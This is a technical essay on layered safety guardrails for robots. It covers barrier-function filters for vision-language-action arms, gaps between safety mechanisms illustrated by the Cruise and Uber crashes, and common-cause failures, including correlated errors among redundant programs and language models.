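Gates usually calculate with a simple model, such as a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity, while a real arm lags behind. Ames, Moeller and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms*, derive from a general theory an earlier result on when the guarantee survives this difference. Let V be a measure of how far the robot's actual velocity is from the commanded one. The low-level controller must shrink V at a rate λ that is greater than α, and the robot must start with enough clearance:

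(λ − α) h ≥ γ V

Here γ measures how strongly the lag reduces the clearance. With α = 1 and λ = 3 per second, the robot needs a starting clearance h of at least γV/2. With a slower controller, where λ = 1.5, the robot needs 2γV, four times as much. The filter also has to include an extra margin for the lag. Raising α can remove conflicts, but it requires either a faster controller or more starting clearance.

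### A barrier around the gripper

AEGIS applies this mathematics to a VLA without retraining it. At the start of a task, a vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to identify the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds the carton in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. The software fits one ellipsoid around those points and another around the gripper. The distance between the two ellipsoids is h.

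The developers tested it on SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated scenes in which an obstacle stands near the target or in the robot's path. The VLA π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs on its own and in 68.9% with AEGIS. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, even though the filter sometimes forces the arm off its course. The developers say the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles, which then hid the target or blocked the way. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, partly because the detours can take the arm to heights that are rare in the VLA's training data, and the VLA behaves erratically there.

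*VLSA* also contains a theorem that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, provided that the software has picked the right obstacle and both ellipsoids completely enclose their objects. Collisions still occurred in 31% of the simulated runs, either because these conditions failed or because the theorem did not cover the collision. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object, or the detector got the object's position wrong. The software also discards the most distant 20% of the surface points as probable errors, which can make the ellipsoid too small.

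The theorem covers only the gripper and one obstacle. Because AEGIS has a single constraint, a conflict like the one on the rail cannot arise. But the filter does not prevent the gripper from hitting a second obstacle, or the forearm from hitting the milk carton while the gripper passes safely above it.

### What the rest of the arm adds

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) measures that last gap. Its filter builds on AEGIS but uses five ellipsoids, which cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. Each ellipsoid adds a constraint to the same optimisation. The table gives results for 1,600 runs per method with stationary obstacles. The methods in the last two rows use identical perception and control software, so they differ only in which parts of the arm they protect.

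| Filter on π0.5 | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 60.0% | 15.1% |
| AEGIS | 30.8% | 64.9% | 49.8% |
| Gripper only | 31.3% | 65.6% | 51.6% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.2% | 61.6% | 52.9% |

Protecting only the gripper leaves the robot exposed. Extending the filter to the wrist and forearm eliminated about a fifth of the collisions that remained with the gripper-only filter. But the share of runs completed without a collision hardly rose, and the difference is not statistically significant. In most of the additional collision-free runs, the arm avoided the obstacle but then failed to finish the task. The share of such runs rose from 17.1% to 21.9%. The VLA generates ten commands at a time and receives no information about the filter's corrections until it generates the next ten, so for up to half a second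 its commands are based on where the arm would have been without those corrections.

Perception errors caused more collisions than the missing coverage did. When the simulator supplied the obstacle's exact shape and position, collisions fell to 21.9% with the gripper-only filter and to 14.4% with the multi-link filter. The remaining 14.4% may occur because the multi-link filter still leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected, and because its model only approximates how the arm's joints move.

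A "collision" in these tests means the obstacle moved more than 1 mm, even if another object pushed it. The figures therefore describe disturbed objects, not injuries. The filter also reduced the median displacement from 148 mm to 33 mm.

### Obstacles that move

AEGIS locates the obstacle only at the start. The multi-link filter follows it by tracking points in the camera image, and updates the obstacle's position every five steps, about four times a second. Across six conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, the collision rate was 65.6% without a filter, 35.7% with AEGIS and 27.3% with the multi-link filter. Task success was about the same without a filter (62.9%) and with the multi-link filter (61.4%). In the condition with the greatest displacement, 30 cm, tracking reduced collisions from 30.3% to 22.4%. Agarwal and Raghunathan also report a small test in which a physical arm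 touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

The obstacles in the simulation moved at 50 mm/s, a tenth of the speed of the person on the rail. They cover about 12 mm between two updates, while the person would cover 12 cm. The filter also has no term for an obstacle's velocity, so it treats each obstacle as stationary at its last known position. On the rail, it would therefore allow the robot to approach the person at up to 0.1 m/s when it should require the robot to retreat at 0.4 m/s or more. The constraints would look compatible, and the conflict would go undetected. Agarwal and Raghunathan name a velocity term as a step towards stronger guarantees.

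The response to an actual conflict is weaker still. If no command satisfies all five constraints, the software records the event and executes the VLA's original command unfiltered. This can happen even with one obstacle. If the gripper has reached past a glass, for example, pulling it back can swing the forearm towards the glass. Kim and colleagues want every command to pass through a gate that nothing can bypass, but this fallback bypasses the filter. Agarwal and Raghunathan accordingly present the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not as a guarantee.

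KNOWS, a filter from *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), makes an emergency stop instead. It treats every movable object as an obstacle except the one the robot is reaching for, and updates all their positions at every step. It identifies the object being reached for from an attention head, a part of the VLA's network that indicates which areas of the image the model is using. This takes 0.8 milliseconds, whereas a separate vision-language model would be too slow to run at every step.

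With moving obstacles, KNOWS had collisions in 27% of runs on average, compared with 71% for a filter that located the obstacle once and 76% for no filter. With stationary obstacles, KNOWS had collisions in 27% of runs and the one-time filter in 21%, although that filter received the obstacle's exact location from the simulator. Park and colleagues protect only the gripper. Their method also gives up some of the independence that Kim and colleagues ask of a guardrail. For example, if the VLA reaches for a wine glass instead of the cup, the filter will probably stop treating the glass as an obstacle.

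*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) goes further in that direction by applying the barrier constraints while the VLA is still generating its actions. It reports that 82.8% of runs on SafeLIBERO were free of collisions and 81.6% of tasks succeeded, both higher than with a barrier filter that corrects single actions. If such results hold up, engineers will have to choose between a filter that works better with one type of model and a separate one that they can test and replace on its own.

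### Turning warnings into geometry

As with the hot pan, an action gate can enforce a rule about context once another mechanism has translated the rule into a region of space. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), by Brunke and colleagues, combines a map of the scene with a language model's judgement about context and passes the resulting constraints to a barrier filter. For example, a robot should not carry a full cup over a laptop. A filter that only prevents collisions would allow this movement, because the cup never touches the laptop. The keep-out zone for this rule is the column of space above the laptop, and it applies while the cup is full.

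Brunke and colleagues demonstrate their filter in several manipulation tasks on a real robot, where it also prevents collisions and enforces the robot's own limits. They leave changing environments and rules based on spatial verbs such as "blocking" to later work. The mathematical guarantee applies to the zone once it exists, but doesn't cover the language model's decision that a zone is needed. If the model fails to recognise the laptop, the filter will let the robot carry the cup over it, because all the filter's conditions are satisfied.

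A rule can also create a zone that already contains the robot. Suppose the robot on the rail is carrying something hot and a new rule raises the required distance from the person to 1.0 m, as in Kim and colleagues' hot-pan example. With the person 0.6 m away, h drops from 0.1 m to −0.4 m. The robot is now outside the safe set, so the theorem that it will stay inside no longer applies. The barrier condition still pushes the robot in the right direction, but it requires a retreat at 0.9 m/s, and the wall limits the robot to 0.2 m/s. Every new rule adds a constraint to the same optimisation, so a mechanism that turns warnings into zones has to check whether the action gate can still satisfy them all. Kim and colleagues intend the action gate to report cases where it can't to the decision gate, but the multi-link filter only logs them.

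The gate can take uncertainty into account in the same way. Kim and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that can't locate an object precisely in poor light. The monitoring layer outputs an ellipsoid that is long in the direction in which the position is least certain, and the gate adds a margin of 8 cm along the long axis and 2 cm along the short one. If the layer reported only a single low confidence score, the robot could only stop or carry on. They suggest mapping uncertainty onto the table in a similar way when a VLA is told to pick up a red cup and several objects could be the one meant. The arm would then slow down near a glass vase and move normally elsewhere.

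The 8 cm and 2 cm margins are illustrative, but the measured errors are of the same order. Agarwal and Raghunathan's software misplaced the centre of a stationary obstacle by a median of 2 cm and located a moving one with an error of nearly 5 cm. When the researchers deliberately shifted a stationary obstacle's ellipsoid by 5 cm, the filter lost about a quarter of its benefit. An additional margin could absorb such errors but would leave the robot less free space.

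On the rail, an extra 8 cm at each end would reduce the permitted stretch from 30 cm to 14 cm, which the person would use up in 0.28 seconds. If the long axes of both ellipsoids pointed across the rail, an extra 2 cm at each end would be enough, leaving the robot 26 cm, which the person would use up in 0.52 seconds.

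## How failures fall between mechanisms

A robot with good detectors, a decision gate and an action gate can still injure someone through a failure that none of them handles. Kim and colleagues claim that their divided guardrail yields "systematic coverage" of action, decision and human-centred safety. They base this claim on the guardrail's external and internal modularity and on the rule that no command may bypass it. These properties assign each category of safety to a mechanism, but they don't ensure that the mechanism handles every dangerous failure in that category.

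Engineers can rely on a guardrail to handle a dangerous failure only if

1. someone has anticipated that kind of failure,
2. a mechanism receives evidence of it,
3. the failure falls within some mechanism's responsibility,
4. the conditions that this mechanism depends on hold,
5. the mechanism responds in time,
6. the response leaves people safer than before.

A gap opens when any of these is false. If each were true for 95% of dangerous failures, independently of the others, coverage would be 0.95⁶, or about 74%. At 99% each, it would be about 94%. These percentages are invented, but they show how small losses add up even when each part of the guardrail looks good on its own.

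### A failure nobody listed

In *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) propose a way to make the list of hazards as complete as possible. The designer first lists everything worth protecting, from a bystander's eyesight to the quality of the soil, and may not leave anything out as unimportant. The designer then lists how each item could be exposed to harm and turns these exposures into accident scenarios. Finally, the designer simulates thousands of variations of each scenario, labels them as safe or unsafe, and uses them to train the robot's models.

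In the worked example, a humanoid robot in a kindergarten has to place objects at least 10 cm from the edge of a table, because a child running past may bump the table and knock a can off. The simulated scenes vary in table size, can weight and lighting, but the label depends only on the distance from the edge.

Suppose the robot puts a pot of hot tea 15 cm from the edge, on a tablecloth that hangs over the side. A toddler pulls the cloth, and the pot falls on him. This placement counts as safe under the 10 cm rule. Since no scenario included a tablecloth, training has made the model more confident that this dangerous placement is safe. The designer can add tablecloths to the list afterwards, but the method doesn't show what else is missing.

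### Nothing to inspect

In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a VLA controls a robot arm. The VLA produces no plan for the decision gate to review, so its commands bypass that gate. The researchers acknowledge that relying on the action gate "mainly enforces action safety", and that signals of uncertainty provide only limited decision safety.

The signal they propose is the entropy of the VLA's predictions,

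H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability the model assigns to each possible next action. If two cups on a table are equally likely targets, H is 1 bit, and the guardrail can slow the arm down. But, as with KnowNo, the robot can be confident about a dangerous action. If someone tells it to tidy up, and the VLA assigns a probability of 0.98 to putting a soft toy on a hot stove and 0.02 to one alternative, H is only 0.14 bits. The arm hits nothing and stays within its joint limits, so the action gate has no reason to intervene either. Kim and colleagues themselves mention the toy on the stove as a hazard that low-level constraints cannot capture.

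Some of the missing evidence may exist inside the VLA, where detectors such as VLA-TuG look for it. Kim and colleagues' monitoring layer does not rely on a model's internal values unless the model explicitly exposes them, because a check built on those values could share the model's errors. This independence protects the guardrail from the VLA's mistakes but leaves the decision gate with less evidence. Engineers could give the gate more evidence by adding a world model that predicts the scene after the motion, though the gate would then depend on the accuracy of that prediction.

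The decision gate is also optional in their warehouse example, where a foundation model identifies objects and conventional software plans the motion. The model may mistake a glass container for a plastic one, causing the robot to grip it too hard. Of their three examples, only the household robot with a language-model planner needs both gates.

### Acceptable steps that add up to harm

Kim and colleagues also warn that a VLA's commands can each be reasonable and still add up to an unsafe path through clutter. Suppose a check rejects any single movement that brings the arm more than 1 cm closer to a vase. An arm that starts 12 cm away and advances 9 mm at a time passes the check every time and hits the vase on the fourteenth step. A control barrier function avoids this because it limits each movement according to the remaining clearance.

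That remedy works only for quantities that some mechanism tracks. Suppose a robot is putting five 2 kg pans on a shelf that can hold 8 kg. Every plan is sensible and every movement is free of collisions, but the shelf collapses when the robot adds the fifth pan. The total load could count as a physical limit, which the action gate would check, or as context, which the decision gate would check. Kim and colleagues require that responsibilities do not overlap, but this rule doesn't ensure that every responsibility is assigned to a mechanism.

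Harm can also build up across several robots. Odinokov and Yavorskiy call it emergent harm when every robot works as designed but the overall result is unsafe. One of their examples is warehouse robots that block one another. If four robots reach a crossing from four sides and each gives way to the one on its right, none of them moves. Every robot still passes its collision filter's checks, even if the robots are standing in front of an emergency exit.

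A similar problem occurs in conversation. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe exchanges that are "locally acceptable yet globally destabilizing", for instance when a system drifts into giving inappropriate advice. Their guardrail therefore evaluates the course of the interaction, not just the latest reply. They used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools.

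A robot's guardrail could review the robot's history in the same way. A simple version would keep a running total of the weight on each shelf. But Ramnauth and colleagues concede that their framework offers no absolute formal guarantees, partly because social norms are hard to turn into measurable criteria. The robot's designers would still have to know which totals to keep.

### Assumptions that nobody guarantees

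Engineers can write down what one mechanism needs from another in an assume-guarantee contract. Each contract states an assumption about the mechanism's inputs and surroundings, and a guarantee about its behaviour that applies only while the assumption holds. Two mechanisms fit together if one's guarantee implies the other's assumption.

Take a camera system that locates a person's hand and a motion filter that keeps the gripper away from it:

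| Mechanism | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The camera has a clear view of the hand | The reported position is always within 3 cm of the true position |
| Filter | The reported position is always within 3 cm of the true position | The gripper stays at least 10 cm from the hand |

The filter keeps the gripper 13 cm from the reported position, so that 10 cm remain even with the largest permitted error. Together, the contracts give

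clear view ⇒ error of at most 3 cm ⇒ distance of at least 10 cm

The two mechanisms are compatible, and each can pass its own tests, but neither guarantees that the camera has a clear view of the hand. As the arm reaches towards the person, it may block that view. If the perception software then keeps reporting the last position it measured, the filter will keep the gripper 13 cm from a place the hand has already left.

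Engineers writing the contract must also specify timing as well as accuracy. A hand moving at 1 m/s covers 3 cm in 30 milliseconds, so a camera system that measures perfectly but only ten times a second breaks the guarantee. Engineers can then use the contract to check the effect of replacing a part. If a new perception model has errors of up to 5 cm, the gripper may come within 8 cm of the hand while the filter's log still records 13 cm.

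In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a stop function for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. They used model checking, a technique that explores every possible behaviour of a program, to verify that the robot stops immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The requirement begins "When the robot detects", so the proof assumes that the robot will detect the obstacle.

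The proof therefore covers what happens after detection, and Benjumea and colleagues state that it excludes sensor processing and the communication software. Before the stop function receives any data, other software reduces a three-dimensional laser scan to two dimensions. If that step removed an overhanging pipe from the data, the robot could hit the pipe without violating the requirement. Stopping "immediately" also assumes a low speed, because no robot stops in zero distance. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² can stop within 5 cm only from speeds below 0.45 m/s, so some other component has to limit its speed.

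Feng and colleagues conclude that analysing a robot's components separately is not enough, because failures rarely stay in the layer where they begin. Contracts make it possible to analyse the connections too, as long as someone has written down the assumptions.

### The right answer, too late

A check can reach the correct answer after the harm has happened. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to assess a video in Agia and colleagues' tests of Sentinel. In that time, a robot or a person can travel a long way:

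| Movement | Speed | Distance in 14 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm at the reduced-speed limit | 0.25 m/s | 3.5 m |
| Slow mobile robot | 0.5 m/s | 7 m |
| Walking child | 1 m/s | 14 m |

An arm would complete several movements over 3.5 m. If it starts 30 cm from a person and moves towards them at 0.25 m/s, the guardrail has 1.2 seconds to detect the danger, decide and bring the arm to a stop.

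The robot could instead move cautiously until the answer arrives, as Kim and colleagues suggest for slow decision gates. But it would have to slow to 7 mm per second to advance no more than 10 cm in 14 seconds. It could also stand still during each check, but a task with twenty checks would then include almost five minutes of waiting, and each approval would still be 14 seconds out of date. A faster model would shorten these delays in proportion, but even a two-second check would exceed the arm's budget of 1.2 seconds.

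### A response that creates a new hazard

A two-legged robot needs power to keep its balance, so an emergency stop that cuts the power may protect a person from the robot's moving arm but make the robot fall on them.

For a rough idea of the impact, treat the robot as a uniform rod 1.7 m tall that tips over about its feet. The top of the rod reaches the floor at

v = √(3gh) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s

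This is 28 times the industrial standard's reduced speed. A real robot's joints bend, so it would fall differently, but anyone standing within 1.7 m would be in danger.

ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, that has to address this hazard. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports on a conference talk about the project by Carole Franklin of A3, an American automation trade association. The industry has found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, so the standard will cover any "dynamically stable" industrial mobile robot, meaning one that can fall over when it loses power. This includes two-legged, four-legged and other balancing robots. Work officially began in May 2025 and now involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, with publication planned for about May 2028. Because the standard is for industrial robots, it may not settle what a humanoid in a home should do.

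A biped can avoid falling by kneeling or sitting down before it cuts its power, but it needs working balance control to do so. RobCo's arm cuts its power at once when the safety system detects an error in itself. A biped that followed the same rule would fall whenever its safety electronics failed. To prevent this, designers would have to make the balance controller as dependable as a safety function, although it is normally part of the robot's main software.

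### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped on top of her and then dragged her about 6 m while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) released the investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, together with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He recommends assuming that the reports present the company as favourably as possible.

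A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian first and threw her in front of the taxi:

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it; the taxi is travelling at 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h; the software classifies this as a side impact |
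| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote operators connect to the taxi |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a mode that gradually stops the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but it treated this collision as a side impact and pulled the taxi over in the outermost lane. It determined where the impact had occurred from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The pedestrian was so close that the relevant laser scanners could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, and the software therefore placed her beside the taxi.

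A map error contributed to the accident. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map misplaced that lane's edge, so the software kept looking for somewhere to stop. One camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed.

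The case mainly illustrates a response that creates a new hazard. The taxi pulled over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite its name, this is only a stable stop and not necessarily the option with the lowest risk. Leaving the traffic lane makes sense after a scraped door, but not when a person is under the car. He suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged the design. He thinks a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath, and that a short wait for the remote operators would be justified. The operators were the right mechanism here, but they connected too late, when the taxi was already pulling over.

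The collision software also needed accurate tracks in an area that the scanners could barely see, and nobody guaranteed that it would have them. Cruise may not have anticipated the scenario. According to Koopman, staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such a collision.

The taxi accident is an imperfect example because the software had a suitable response, the emergency stop, and a correct classification would have triggered it, so the accident can also be described as an ordinary error in a single mechanism. By contrast, a biped that loses power falls even if every mechanism makes the correct decision. The collision response was also part of the taxi's driving system, whereas Kim and colleagues' guardrail would be independent.

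It is less clear whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian in the first place. Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable, but Koopman cites a later passage in the same analysis stating that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented it. Braking hard at 0.8 g, the taxi would have needed about 4.3 m of the available 6.6 m to stop. That would have left 0.27 seconds for the software and the brakes to react, but the software took 0.53 seconds just to send the braking command.

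### Uber, March 2018

An Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes with an operator in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB's investigation page, it was approaching at 45 mph (72 km/h) when the woman began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

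The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. At 72 km/h, the car was then more than 110 m away. But the software kept changing its classification of her. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and lost the record of her earlier movement. Whenever it classified her as unknown, it assumed she was stationary. It therefore had no reliable way to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

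In the fatal Uber accident in Tempe, the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. A feature called action suppression then delayed braking by one second, because Uber's engineers wanted to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Emergency braking began 0.2 seconds before the impact, according to *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a commentary that PBL posted to a mailing list for safety engineers.

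A rough calculation shows how much the delay raised the impact speed. It assumes a constant 72 km/h before braking, a dry road and brakes that reach 0.8 g instantly. Braking over the full 24 m, the distance covered in 1.2 seconds at that speed, would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 km/h. Braking over the last 4 m reduces it only to about 67 km/h.

Two kinds of gap fit this case well. The path prediction needed a continuous record of each object's movement, but the classification software didn't guarantee one. The delay is an example of the right response coming too late, although the engineers had added it deliberately to reduce false alarms.

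The crash also involved a failure missing from the designers' list, since the software did not account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. This part of the fit is weaker because Uber's omission was much easier to foresee than a toddler pulling on a tablecloth. PBL argues that any proper process for identifying hazards would have revealed the inappropriate object categories, because pedestrians are a well-known group of vulnerable road users.

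The Volvo's own safety equipment fits none of the six conditions well. The investigation's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking as factory equipment, but Volvo's collision avoidance was not active. Uber had disabled the emergency braking because its radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors. PBL objects that using different radar frequencies would have been better. Like the bridged inputs on RobCo's robot, this gap came from a decision to switch off a protection, not from how the designers had divided the work.

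The remaining safeguard was the operator. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the NTSB found an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in its test cars and rarely checked on the operators it had. A list of technical mechanisms would not show these weaknesses.

### Whether an undivided system would do better

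Defenders of a divided guardrail can reply that an undivided system has the same gaps, but they are harder to see. They can cite Kim and colleagues, who note that an end-to-end policy exposes few intermediate results, which makes it hard to distinguish a perception error from a poor choice of action. Kim and colleagues also point out that real-world training data rarely contain catastrophic failures, so a single learned guardrail would have few examples to learn from.

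The reply is convincing for gaps that do not come from dividing safety among mechanisms. A hazard that designers have not thought of is probably missing from the training data as well. A single network large enough to assess context may respond as slowly as a large decision gate. A biped also falls when it loses power, whatever kind of system cuts the power.

Other gaps exist only because engineers divided the work. A decision gate does nothing when there is no plan, because its designers built it to check plans. A single network doesn't have to pass a pedestrian's track from a classifier to a separate predictor, so it avoids that particular handoff failure, though it may make a similar error internally. It might also recognise the overloaded shelf without anyone deciding whether the load is a physical limit or a matter of context. Without an experiment, Kim and colleagues cannot show which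 design has fewer gaps.

The defenders have a stronger case when they say that gaps are harder to find in an undivided system. Exponent could trace the Cruise accident to a lost track, a side-impact label and a wrong lane edge because the taxi's software handled each of these as a separate result. If a network had turned images directly into steering and braking, the investigators would have had much less evidence. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that the interfaces between their four layers let engineers trace how a risk spreads.

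However, these records prevent an accident only if engineers use them to look for gaps beforehand. Division can also give false reassurance, because each part may pass its own tests even when the whole system fails. Exponent found no faulty component in a taxi that had dragged a person along the road. The defenders' argument is a good reason to divide a guardrail, but it does not establish that coverage is systematic. It supports only the claim that each category of danger has a responsible mechanism and that engineers have a better chance of finding out what that mechanism misses.

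Even when responsibilities are clearly divided, it can be hard to predict which mechanism will help. The Cruise taxi might have dragged the pedestrian up to 30 m. It stopped after 6 m because her body held back a wheel and the software detected the mismatch in wheel rotation, though it never recognised that someone was under the car.

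## Overlapping mechanisms and shared causes of failure

The Cruise taxi's wheel-rotation check happened to act as a second defence. Under the rule of non-overlapping responsibilities that Kim and colleagues set for their guardrail, such a defence would exist only by chance. If the only mechanism responsible for hot objects misses 1 in 100 dangerous plans, the robot carries out 1 in 100 of those plans.

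Exclusive responsibility makes testing easier, and overlap makes faults harder to notice. If the action gate keeps correcting plans that the decision gate should have rejected, the decision gate can stop working without visible effect until there is a plan the action gate can't correct. Engineers can avoid most of this problem by making one mechanism responsible for each kind of failure, adding a second check for the same failure, and logging the two results separately. But the second check is useful only if it works when the first one fails.

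### The beta factor

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more mechanisms fail for the same underlying reason. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes an aircraft that broke up in flight while carrying a bomb with four safety mechanisms. The accident defeated three of them, because the fall disengaged one and the break-up made two others ineffective. Zio (2025), in lecture notes on dependent failures, warns that calculations that leave out such cases grossly underestimate the risk.

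Suppose two mechanisms each miss 1 dangerous situation in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss in 0.01 × 0.01 of the situations, or 1 in 10,000. The beta factor, β, is the share of each mechanism's misses that has a common cause. Because a common cause defeats both mechanisms at once, the probability that both miss is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where p is the miss rate of each mechanism. With β = 5%, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is 0.00009, which gives about 6 in 10,000. According to *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology* (2024), this is the best known and most widely used of several models for common causes. The table shows how many of 10,000 dangerous situations every mechanism misses, if each one alone misses 100.

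| β | Two mechanisms | Three mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2% | 3 | 2 |
| 5% | 6 | 5 |
| 20% | 21 | 20 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

If the mechanisms' misses are independent, adding a third mechanism reduces the joint misses by a factor of 100. If β = 5%, the third mechanism prevents only one in six of them, because the shared cause defeats it too.

A weaker but more independent check can therefore be the better choice. Suppose a detector that misses 1% needs a partner. Adding a second detector that also misses 1%, with β = 20%, leaves 21 joint misses in 10,000. Adding a crude sensor that misses 5%, independently of the first, leaves 5. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same argument about research on AI safety techniques, and recommends often prioritising less correlated techniques over individually more reliable ones.

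Two mechanisms can also miss the same danger without a single identifiable cause, because some situations are harder than others. Suppose neither mechanism misses in 95% of dangerous situations, and each misses one in five of the remaining 5%, perhaps those with steam or glare. Each then misses 1 in 100 overall. If their misses were independent across all dangerous situations, both would miss in 1 in 10,000. But even if their misses are independent only within the difficult group, both miss in 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 of dangerous situations, or 20 in 10,000.

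### The ISO 13849-1 score

ISO 13849-1 deals with common causes of failure through a checklist. Reer Safety's *CCF evaluation for redundant architectures*, a guide from a maker of safety devices, explains that the standard assigns a total of 100 points to ten measures. They include separating the two channels of a safety circuit, using diverse designs, training the designers, and protecting the equipment from electromagnetic interference. If a design scores at least 65 points, the designer may assume that common causes account for no more than 2% of failures. Otherwise, the designer has to add measures.

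In the table above, a beta factor of 2% raises the number of joint misses from one to three, a modest penalty. But the score counts precautions rather than failures. *Typical Common Cause?*, a practitioner's blog post and a weak source, reports that a 2015 study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF used field data from industrial safety systems and found beta factors that were "surprisingly high" for anyone used to assuming 2%.

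The checklist also suits electronics better than neural networks. Protection against environmental influences earns 25 points, one of the largest scores on the list. Two networks on separate, well-shielded computers could earn those points and still make the same mistake because they were trained on the same photographs.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers once hoped that separate teams of programmers would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. The Airbus A310 used a related design with two programs for its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs' results differed.

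*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared every result with that of a carefully checked reference program.

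Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent (about 126, as implied by the published test statistic). In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about twice if their failures had been independent.

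About half of the faults found involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson attribute such faults to gaps in the students' understanding of mathematics, not to the specification. The result shows that an N-version system may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but they caution that it doesn't show N-version programming to be useless and that they tested only one small problem.

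Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. In all three languages, the typical mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues also cite Eckhardt and Lee's earlier theoretical argument that versions written from one specification can't be assumed to fail independently, because programmers tend to misread its difficult parts in the same way.

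Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. However, more than half of the single-program failures came from one very poor program, which the other two in a trio could usually outvote. Of all possible trios, 68% never failed. The rest failed an average of about 416 times, close to the maximum of 419, so voting usually either eliminated the failures or left the shared mistake uncorrected.

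### Shared errors in language and vision models

Many foundation models learn from the same websites, so they can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one test, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second test, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

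Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing a plan checker with a more accurate model could therefore make it less independent of the planner. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

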